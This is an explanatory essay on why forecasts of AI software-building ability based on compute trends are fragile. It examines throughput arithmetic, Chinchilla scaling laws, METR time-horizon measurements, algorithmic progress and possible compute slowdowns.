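# Why forecasts of AI-built software from compute trends are fragile

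## How a compute trend becomes a forecast about software

Many forecasts of what AI will be able to build start with how much computing power AI companies can buy, which has grown exponentially for more than a decade. A forecaster extends this trend to a future year, estimates how good or how numerous that year's models will be, and uses that estimate to predict what software they could write. This method, called extrapolation, assumes that whatever caused the trend will persist.

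Forecasters mostly use "compute" to mean an amount of calculation, which they count in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one addition or one multiplication. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the term more broadly to include hardware, software and infrastructure. Developers use compute both to train models and to run them. Training compute is used once to make a model, by adjusting billions of its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts text well. Inference compute is used each time somebody runs the finished model, including for the reasoning it writes out before answering and any repeated attempts. Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one.

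A language model by itself only returns text. A coding agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, so that it can write code, run it, read the errors and revise without a person at each step. The software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions is the harness (many researchers call it scaffolding). A harness can be very simple. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes one whose core is a few lines of script that start a new session of Claude, his employer Anthropic's model, whenever the last session ends.

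Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmark scores are the usual evidence that a model has improved, but they are an imperfect guide to ordinary use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the difference between results in controlled tests and performance in real settings the "evaluation gap".

### From compute to lines of code

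Two kinds of forecast start from these quantities. A throughput forecast holds a model's ability fixed and estimates how much it could produce by converting compute into tokens and tokens into lines of code. A capability forecast estimates what future models will be able to do. It uses compute to predict model quality, quality to predict the length of task a model can finish, and task length to predict when models can complete whole projects.

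Throughput is the simpler of the two. The numbers below are an illustration, and describe no particular company.

- A fleet of chips can do 10^20 FLOP per second at its peak and runs at 30% of that, which leaves 3 × 10^19 useful FLOP per second.
- Each token takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP, so the fleet handles 150 million tokens per second.
- A line of code is about 10 tokens. If every token ended up in the program, that would be 15 million lines per second.
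- Agents read, reason, retry and throw work away. If they process 100 tokens for each token they keep, 150,000 lines per second remain.

At that rate, 40 million lines take 267 seconds, or about four and a half minutes. Forty million lines is about the size of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) gives a count of 40,063,856. In *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, the blogger sk found about 42.6 million lines in the development version of June 2026, which would still take less than five minutes. About 32.4 million of those lines were code, and the rest were comments and blank lines.

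None of the inputs is outlandish. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI's hardware for running models could do around 10^25 FLOP a day in 2025, and the imaginary fleet has about a quarter of that capacity. The compute per token follows from a rule of thumb that each parameter the model activates for a token contributes one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 had 50 to 300 billion active parameters, which implies 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. The figure of 10 tokens per line fits the Linux source that sk measured, which averages about 37 bytes a line, or nine to ten tokens at the usual four characters each.

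The figure of 30% use is generous, though, because it is the top of the 5% to 30% range that Epoch AI assumed. At 5%, the kernel takes 27 minutes. The rule of 2 FLOP per parameter also leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each new token to all the tokens before it. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer. Peak FLOP also overstates what the chips deliver, because they often wait for data from memory while the model is writing output. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) accounts for both effects in its estimate for a large open model running on every Nvidia Blackwell chip in the world at the end of 2025. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the chips could produce 20 billion output tokens per second. With 128,000 tokens of input, which is closer to a long coding session, they could produce 500 million, a fortieth as many.

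The least certain number is the last one, the 100 tokens processed for each token kept. Carlini's experiment is one of the few checks on it. He set 16 agents to write a C compiler (a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run), and over two weeks they produced about 100,000 lines. They generated 140 million output tokens and read 2 billion input tokens, at a cost of just under $20,000. At 10 tokens a line, that is 140 output tokens for each token kept, or over 2,000 if input is counted too. With the higher number, the kernel in the illustration takes an hour and a half. The true figure probably lies in between, because servers store intermediate results, so rereading text takes less compute than reading it the first time.

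Adding the trend turns this calculation about the present into a forecast. Epoch AI estimates that the world's inference capacity, for a model of fixed size, grows 3.4-fold a year. If the fleet that now writes the kernel in four and a half minutes grew at that rate, it would take about 80 seconds a year later.

Serious throughput forecasts have the same structure and openly report their uncertainty. To estimate the number of digital workers, Epoch AI put OpenAI's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day and divided it by the number of tokens in a day of human work. Basing that divisor on the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, gives 240,000 tokens a day and therefore 80 million workers. Basing it on the tokens GPT-5 used for software tasks that take a person a known time gives between 2.4 and 24 million. The combined median was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to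 around 300 million, a roughly 750-fold range. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies the same weakness, which is that the number of tokens required for a unit of useful work is poorly measured.

### What is wrong with the five-minute kernel

Even after these corrections, large software still looks absurdly cheap. Carlini's compiler cost about 20 cents a line, and at that price a kernel of 40 million lines would cost $8 million. One of the counting tools that sk ran on the kernel also estimates the cost of developing it from scratch, using COCOMO, an established formula that estimates effort and cost from line counts. Its estimate was about $1.47 billion. By those two figures, the price of a kernel has fallen by more than 99%.

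For $8 million, however, the agents would produce 40 million lines of code, and the calculation doesn't account for the quality of that code. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes in *Changes to Writing code is cheap now* that new code has dropped in price to "almost free", while good code "remains significantly more expensive than that". Carlini reports that his compiler, with all its optimisations on, produces less efficient code than GCC, the standard free compiler, does with all its optimisations off.

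The formula includes size only as a multiplier, so forty million lines count as 400 independent programs of 100,000 lines each. The parts of a real system depend on one another, which caused trouble for Carlini even in a project much smaller than a kernel. Near the end of the project, new features and bug fixes frequently broke things that had worked before.

Correctness is separate from quality, since tidy code can compute the wrong answer. The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini tried and could build a working Linux kernel, but it failed to build some other projects and used GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. Whether the last 1% matters depends on the program, and it matters a great deal for a kernel because every other program on the machine relies on it.

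The fourth missing term is human time. The $20,000 paid for tokens but not for Carlini's time, and he put most of his effort into the tests and feedback that kept the agents on track. He could also use existing test suites and check results against GCC. Somebody building a new kind of product has no such tests or reference program, and has to decide what counts as a correct result.

More compute can make up for some of this, because agents can test their work and rewrite what fails. But rewriting raises the number of tokens per kept line by an amount that depends on the project, and the five-minute figure relied on a guess of 100 tokens per kept line.

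### From compute to whole projects

Capability forecasts estimate whether a model can do the job, which throughput does not measure. They do this in stages, each using the result of the one before.

1. Money and chips become training compute. Gopal Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and researchers checked, put the growth for leading models at roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010.
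2. Training compute becomes model quality. Here forecasters rely on scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute. They add an allowance for algorithmic progress, meaning better methods or data that reach the same capability with less training compute.
3. Model quality becomes task length. The usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%.
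4. Task length becomes projects. The forecaster assumes that an agent able to finish a week's or a month's work can also produce a software system, alone or alongside copies of itself.

Assuming a different growth rate at just one step of the forecast can shift the predicted date by years. Sarma and colleagues note that agents could carry out weeklong subprojects by the late 2020s if the long-run trend in time horizons holds, and as early as late 2026 or early 2027 if the recent, faster trend continues.

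Errors in the links of a forecast multiply. Suppose each of the four links could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction. In the worst case, all four err the same way and the forecast is off by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If the errors are independent, some of them will cancel. On a log scale, where multiplication becomes addition, each error can be treated as having a standard deviation of one doubling. The squares of independent standard deviations add, so the total is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2 doublings, or a factor of 4.

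Assuming that the links' errors are independent understates the forecast's uncertainty. If developers train on material that resembles the benchmarks, model quality and task length will both be overestimated. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors in every pair of links, the typical error rises from a factor of 4 to about 9.

Defenders of trend forecasts can fairly reply that even a large error in the level of a trend moves the forecast date only a little. When a quantity grows fourfold a year, an error by a factor of 16 moves the date by two years. But this holds only if the growth rate is right, because an error in the rate compounds every year. Sarma and colleagues give a range of fourfold to sixfold annual growth for the first link. Over four years, fourfold growth multiplies compute by 256 and sixfold growth by 1,296, so this link alone opens a gap of about fivefold. The *International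 AI Safety Report 2026* projects a wider range for algorithmic progress, with training methods using compute two to six times more efficiently each year. Over four years, the two ends of that range differ by a factor of 81.

None of this arithmetic covers a link that the forecaster has left out. If software projects need something beyond the ability to complete longer tasks, the forecast can be wrong by any amount, and reducing the uncertainty in the other links will not correct it.

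Chains like this can also produce estimates that are too low. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Ege Erdil (2025) examines economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of what AI would add to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu estimated that language models could automate about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, and that automation would be profitable for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Multiplying that by a productivity gain of about 17.6% per task gives 0.8%. Erdil accepts this as a reasonable estimate for a slightly better version of existing models, but he objects that every factor described what AI could do at the time, so the estimate excluded tasks that AI could not yet do.

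### Why forecasters use the trends anyway

Compute, unlike intelligence, can be measured. Outsiders can estimate chips, money and operations, and anyone who builds a model on these quantities has to write down assumptions that others can challenge. The trends have also been regular. Sarma and colleagues describe scaling laws as surprisingly consistent while compute grew by several orders of magnitude, and few relationships in technology forecasting have been as consistent.

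Asking people for their predictions instead has a poor record. Sarma and colleagues report that the median AI researcher in a 2022 survey expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2060, and that a similar survey a year later gave 2047. In the later survey, a similar-sounding question about the full automation of labour got a median of 2116. None of those dates has arrived, so the surveys show that judgement is unstable, but not that a trend line would have been more accurate. For claims that can now be checked, Erdil points to a 2016 table of what AI could and could not do, which does not mention programming.

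Erdil thinks extrapolation works best for tasks that AI can already do with minimal competence, and badly for tasks it cannot yet do. Which group large software belongs to has been changing quickly. Carlini gave the compiler project to each model in Anthropic's Claude 4 series. The early models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any big real project, and its successor, Opus 4.6, produced one that compiled Linux. The early attempts alone would have given a forecaster almost no trend to extrapolate.

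## From training compute to model capability

The step from training compute to model quality is better supported by data than any later step in a capability forecast, but the data measure something much narrower than the ability to write software. A scaling law predicts a model's loss, which measures its error in predicting the next token of a text. The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and researchers average this over a large body of text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

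### What a scaling law predicts

The best-known formula dates from 2022. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final losses with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
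- E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text completely.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size, and B/D^β the extra loss that comes from limited training data.
- A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers chose to fit their results.

The last two terms together are the reducible error, the part that more compute can remove. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so compute is C ≈ 6ND, and someone with ten times the compute can increase both N and D by √10, or about 3.16. With the original constants, α = 0.339 and β = 0.285, the size term falls to 3.16^−0.339 = 0.68 of its old value and the data term to 3.16^−0.285 = 0.72, so the reducible error falls by about 30%. The exact best split between N and D also gives about 30%, because the reducible error then shrinks as C^(−αβ/(α+β)) = C^−0.155, and 10^−0.155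 is 0.70.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their formula by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.92, of which 1.69 is the floor E. Tenfold compute would cut the remaining 0.23 by about 30%, which would lower the total loss to about 1.85, a fall of less than 4%. The typical (geometric mean) probability the model assigns to the correct next token would rise from 14.6% to 15.7%.

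Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) revised the constants in *Chinchilla Scaling* by refitting the formula to 240 of the original data points, which they recovered from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart. The original fit was poor for two reasons. The original paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which biases the data term by about 13%, and the fitting program stopped too early. The early stop also explained why the original error ranges were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

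| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A and α | 406 and 0.339 | 482 and 0.348 |
| B and β | 411 and 0.285 | 2,085 and 0.366 |
| Best number of training tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |
| Cut in reducible error from tenfold compute | 30% | 34% |
| Reducible error left in Chinchilla | 0.23 | 0.16 |

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms that the practical advice to train on 20 tokens per parameter holds up well. Chinchilla itself used that ratio, which was based on two other methods in the 2022 paper. However, the estimate of the lowest achievable loss rose, which reduced the estimated remaining improvement by about a third.

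An earlier law was less reliable, although it was regular over many orders of magnitude. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to make their models 5.5 times larger but train them on only 1.8 times as much data. Developers followed this advice for two years and built models that were too large for their data. Chinchilla then beat Gopher, a model four times its size, using the same amount of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues traced the mistake to small training runs and to a training schedule that Kaplan's team had not adjusted to the length of each run.

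*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the 2022 formula closely matches the runs used to fit it, but predicts larger runs less accurately as the gap in compute widens. The formula also depends on the training text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) points out that the original formula gives a recommended size of 40 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget, while a different method applied to another dataset gives 73 billion.

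Forecasters can't infer a model's loss from its training compute alone, because developers have also stopped dividing compute in the way the formula recommends. They often train a small model for much longer than is efficient, since small models cost less to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, was trained on about 1,875 tokens per parameter. It took roughly a fifth more training compute than Chinchilla, but its reducible error is about 30% higher under the corrected formula. This comparison is rough because the two models used different data.

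### From prediction error to a coding score

Suppose we did know the loss. A program either works or it doesn't, and nothing in the formula mentions programs.

If a task takes 50 steps, all of which must be right, and errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 0.5% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 8% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 61% of the time. Steady improvement in the share of correct steps therefore looks like almost no progress and then a leap when only finished tasks are measured. Researchers call abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow "emergent", but the choice of metric alone can make them seem sudden.

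Users want a finished program, so forecasting a smoother metric such as loss is not enough. To predict whether an agent will finish the program, a forecaster also needs three things that the loss doesn't measure: how many steps the task has, whether errors cluster, and how many of them the agent will catch.

Benchmark scores have a floor and a ceiling. On a multiple-choice test, a weak model scores about as well as a guesser, so early improvements don't show up in its score, and a score near the top has little room to rise. Sarma and colleagues report that accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, close to the roughly 90% that human experts reach. Extending that trend in a straight line for another four years would give a score well above 100%.

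Some training methods also become useful only above a certain scale. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter suggests that training on human feedback and training models to reason before they answer would probably not have been worthwhile on a model as small as GPT-2, but became important at the scale of GPT-4. Experiments on small models would have missed the value of both methods, which come after the stage of training that the scaling law describes. Conversely, ideas that look good at small scale often disappoint at large scale.

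Lower loss still goes with better performance on average. Chinchilla, for example, had a lower loss than Gopher and beat it across a large range of tests. But it is hard to predict which tasks will improve as loss falls, and when.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) ran the most relevant direct test in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They compared compute directly with the 50% time horizon, without going through loss, in two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in compute but share almost the same methods. For most of these models, they inferred the horizon from other benchmarks. The points lay close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, and one shared slope explained 91% of the variation within each family, or 95% after they corrected for models whose developers had divided compute inefficiently.

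The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute made the horizon about 2.8 times longer. That is far more useful for a software forecast than a 30% cut in reducible error. But the estimate rests on 30 data points from two model families, and the line flattens somewhat at the highest levels of compute, which matter most for a forecast.

### How much of the gain belongs to compute

Fitting a line through models of many generations gives a much steeper slope. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the growth in training compute at about 4.5-fold a year. At that rate, compute grows tenfold in about 18 months, during which the horizon grew about sixfold. Within a single family, tenfold compute lengthened the horizon less than threefold, but a forecaster who compared only the trends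 in compute and time horizon would conclude that it lengthens the horizon sixfold.

Compute, algorithms and data all advanced together over time, so a fit against any one of them, or against the date, also includes the effects of the others. Despite this confounding, a forecast may still be right as long as they keep advancing together. The forecast fails once compute slows and the others do not, or the reverse.

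To separate the contributions of software and compute, researchers estimate how much training compute algorithmic progress saves each year. In his main estimate, based on Whitfill and colleagues, Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in time horizon to software (range 31% to 71%) and the rest to compute. Two other methods put software's share at 52% and 40%. About half each is a reasonable summary, though the methods share some data.

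The annual rates are much less settled. Epoch AI's essay collects them:

- Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated a 3-fold improvement per year, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 64.
- Whitfill and colleagues' model also implies roughly 3-fold, with an interval from 2 to 40.
- Ho and colleagues (2025) got 6-fold, 10-fold and 20-fold from three different methods.
- Scher (2025) settled on 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

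The essay's best guess is around 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though its author admits that this might change from day to day. A paper by the same author assumed that every company had equally good software at any given time. Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate.

These ranges greatly affect a software forecast. With the slope from the Llama and Qwen families, software progress of 2-fold a year would lengthen the time horizon by a factor of 1.4 each year, even if compute stayed constant, while progress of 50-fold a year would lengthen it by a factor of almost 6.

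Ranking models by training compute can be badly misleading. A forecast based on training compute would have underestimated GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI's Grok 4. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the training compute. The two companies reached similar performance using different methods and data, so the fivefold saving doesn't measure a month of progress. Treating it that way would imply an absurd saving of about 240 million-fold a year (5^12).

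Better data probably accounts for much of what people call algorithmic progress. Developers now filter and write training text for the tasks they care about, and train small models on the output of large ones, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capability with 3% of the compute. The usual accounting leaves out the compute that went into the larger model, so some of the apparent saving is compute that was used earlier.

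A deeper problem is that gains in capability can't always be cleanly divided between software and compute, because the benefit of an innovation can depend on scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of model to measure what each innovation had contributed, in experiments that Epoch AI describes. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. At 10^15 FLOP, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to do equally well. At 3 × 10^16 FLOP, it needed 26 times less, so its advantage was about four times as large at the larger scale.

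If this holds at the frontier, algorithmic progress would slow when compute growth does. Tadepalli notes that, in Gundlach's accounting, only about 2.6-fold of the 6,930-fold total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 was independent of scale. I would treat that number with caution, because it extrapolates to 10^23 FLOP from experiments that stopped at 10^18, and those experiments did not test improvements in data.

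### What could slow compute down

Compute can't grow several-fold a year forever, because somebody has to pay for it and build it. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI focused on lead time, the delay between planning a model and deploying it. A company can rent $30 million worth of chips almost immediately. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build, and a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three. An investment of around $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take four to five years.

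Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. Investors add to the delay, since few will commit hundreds of billions of dollars before seeing what the previous round earned. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. Extending that trend gives a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it until around 2035.

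This estimate is debatable. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when such projects usually take one to two years, and Epoch AI accepts that the effect could be half as large. The estimate also concerns a company's total compute, so a company can keep increasing the size of its training runs for another year or two by taking compute from other uses.

### What a slowdown would do to task length

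Software may account for about half the gain. Whitfill and colleagues argue that this half would also slow when compute growth slows, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms.

1. The time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the quality of the software S. So Y = F(S × C), where F can be any smooth function.
2. Software improves through experiments, which take compute X. Its rate of improvement is dS/dt ∝ S^(1−b) × X^λ, where λ measures how much extra experiments help and b how much harder new ideas become to find.
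3. Dividing by S gives the growth rate of software, which is proportional to X^λ / S^b. It can stay constant only if the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast, so software settles at λ/b times the growth rate of experimental compute. At recent rates this takes months.
4. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of research compute, both grow at the same rate g. Effective compute then grows at g × (1 + λ/b).
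5. The growth rate of the horizon is the growth rate of effective compute times the slope of F on logarithmic scales. Horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so that slope must have been constant.

Everything in the last step except g is now constant, so the horizon's logarithmic growth rate is proportional to compute's. If compute growth slows from fourfold to twofold a year, both rates halve, and a seven-month doubling time for the horizon becomes fourteen months.

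Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, which the press reported in September 2025. In those projections, compute grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and then slows. A model that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 rather than 2029, the date the simple trend gave. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period.

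The delays are longer still if compute has diminishing returns. The levelling-off in the data suggests that the slope may be declining, and allowing for this in the model raises the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability from two years to seven. In the basic model, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the horizon by 50%. Adding human researchers to the model reduces that cut only slightly, to about 45%.

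The derivation is sound, but the evidence for its main assumption is thin. Any two quantities that grow exponentially at steady rates are proportional on logarithmic scales, whatever causes the growth, so the history from 2019 to 2025 would look the same if talent or data had been driving progress. The Llama and Qwen comparison supports the constant slope in step 5, but it cannot test step 2, which assumes that experiments are the only input to better software. Whitfill and colleagues concede that other models could fit the comparison equally well. The dates are best read as showing what happens if compute is the bottleneck.

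### If AI systems do the research

Step 2 leaves out research labour, so it excludes by assumption a case that many forecasters worry about. If AI systems could do the work of AI researchers, better models would produce better software, which would produce better models, without any new chips. Whitfill and colleagues state that their model holds only until such a loop begins. After that, a forecast based on compute would underestimate the pace of progress, possibly by a lot.

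According to Tadepalli, the loop would require AI systems to be able to do a growing share of research tasks, or the human share would become the bottleneck. The systems must also need less compute to run, or a fixed stock of chips could not support enough work on all those tasks. Each condition is met if a ratio exceeds 1. He estimates a ratio of 3.45 for the share of tasks, well above 1, but only 1.07 for efficiency. The second estimate means that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times more efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to sustain the next doubling.

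When Tadepalli included uncertainty, both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. He warns that this is not the probability that the loop will happen, because the inputs are too poor to support one. The rate of efficiency progress is as poorly known here as above, and it contributes more to the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined.

His model leaves out the compute that experiments need, which is the only thing that matters in Whitfill and colleagues' model. The disagreement is therefore about whether plentiful research labour can make up for scarce experiments. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu have tried to measure this. In their estimates, labour and compute replace each other easily when all research compute is counted, but not at all when only experiments at the scale of the largest models are counted.

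### Forecasts that set a compute threshold

Earlier forecasters avoided the question of how capability grows. They picked an amount of compute that ought to be enough for a given capability and estimated when somebody could afford it. The most influential of these forecasts was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" for the funder Open Philanthropy. She started from estimates of the human brain's computing capacity, converted them into the compute needed to train a comparable machine, and projected when falling costs and rising budgets would make that training affordable. Her median date was around 2050.

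People could check only the projections of cost and spending, and updating these has moved the forecast date earlier. The date depends far more on the compute threshold. Sarma and colleagues note that estimates of the brain's compute vary by orders of magnitude, and that the link from brain-equivalent compute to general intelligence is "assumed rather than demonstrated". A hundredfold error in the threshold moves the date by only three years when compute grows 4.5-fold a year, but by thirteen if growth slows to a doubling every two years.

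Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) estimates compute requirements from the scaling law instead of from the brain. Reducible error measures how much a model's text differs statistically from human text. The smaller this error, the more text a judge must read to tell the two apart. The forecaster chooses a length, such as that of a research paper, and calculates how much compute a model would need to write text of that length that passes as human.

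A simplified version of the calculation shows how sensitive the compute threshold is to the fitted constants. An ideal judge reading human text gains evidence equal, on average, to the reducible error with each token, and needs 4.6 units to reach odds of 99 to 1. For a 5,000-token text to fall just short of that, the reducible error must be about 0.0009. Reaching that error takes roughly 10^36 FLOP when extrapolating from Chinchilla with the corrected constants, and about 10^39 with the original ones. A fault in a curve-fitting program caused only a small difference in exponents, but it changes the threshold by a factor of nearly a thousand because the calculation extends the law more than twelve orders of magnitude beyond Chinchilla.

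The main assumption of the Direct Approach is that a model able to write like an expert can also do the expert's work. Even a perfect scaling law would not show that this is true. It is doubtful for software, because a model could imitate the look of a large codebase without producing one that runs. A model could also write a working program that no reader would mistake for human code, so imitating experts may not be necessary either.

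## Extending the trend in task length

Time horizons are measured in hours of human labour, so forecasters who use them don't have to work out how a model's prediction error translates into useful work. If they trust the trend, they can extend it to estimate when a model will manage a day's programming, a month's, or a large team's. Nearly all the measurements come from METR, a non-profit research group that tests what AI models can do on their own.

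### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method.

1. METR assembles tasks of very different lengths. The original 170 included 66 small steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, 97 tasks of 1 minute to 30 hours from a collection called HCAST, and 7 machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A program scores every answer.
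2. Skilled people attempt the tasks against the clock. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, but no prior knowledge of the particular task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 21 tasks without such times, researchers estimated the length.
3. Each model attempts each task about eight times, and METR records every attempt as a success or a failure.
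4. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from certain success to certain failure, to each model's results: p = σ(β × (log h − log t)). Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length for a person, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The fit chooses β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h. When t equals h the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.
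5. METR plots log h for the leading models against their release dates and fits a straight line. The slope of that line gives the doubling time.

The curve is easier to read as odds of success, which are (h/t)^β. According to Epoch AI, the odds on METR's curves for early 2025 fell by a factor of four when tasks became four times longer, so β was about 1. With that β, a model with a two-hour horizon completes a third of four-hour tasks and a ninth of sixteen-hour tasks.

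These horizons are averages over uneven results. For example, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new readings, reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people rather than how long an agent works, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

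### The readings and their doubling times

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had grown from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days (95% interval: 166 to 240). In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1. In March it corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12.

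| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3 to 13.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours |
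| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 3.1 to 12.8 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 8.5 to 55.1 hours |

The first three rows are METR's January figures. The others include the correction and come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data file in October 2026.

With the new suite, METR put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. After the correction, the doubling time since 2023 is 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158 days.

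Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. The old suite gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. On the new suite, estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Kwa and colleagues also applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects, and got a doubling time of about 70 days. They suspect this is too short because annotators underestimated how long the easier tasks take.

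METR's most recent update is from November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse at work that needs judgement. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

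### From a doubling time to a date

To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster counts the doublings between the current horizon and the target, then multiplies by the doubling time. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is log2(167/12) = 3.8 doublings from Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours. A project of 100 person-years takes about 200,000 hours, which is 14 doublings away.

| Doubling time | Month-long task | 100-person-year project |
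|---|---|---|
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | early 2027 | mid-2029 |
| 130 days (trend since 2023) | mid-2027 | early 2031 |
| 207 days (trend from 2019 to 2025) | spring 2028 | early 2034 |

If the true horizon in February 2026 was 6 or 24 hours instead of 12, every date moves by one doubling time, or three to seven months. But the choice of slope moves the date of the large project by four and a half years. This is why METR's researchers care more about the slope than about the measurement for any one model.

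But the measured horizons can be wrong by much more than a factor of two. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, covers 3.5 doublings, which would take ten months at the fast rate and two years at the slow one. An unusual measurement at the end of the series also changes the recent slope. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 100 days. If the comparison ends instead at GPT-5.4, released a month later, the doubling time is about 150 days.

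Kwa and colleagues made the same calculation in 2025 and got a central estimate of mid-2029 for month-long tasks. Their 80% interval was about two years wide. It excluded future changes in the trend and the difference between test tasks and real work, which they considered the larger part of their uncertainty. The table's slow trend gives a date a year earlier because it starts from Opus 4.6, which was well above the old trend line. That line would have reached only about two and a half hours by February 2026.

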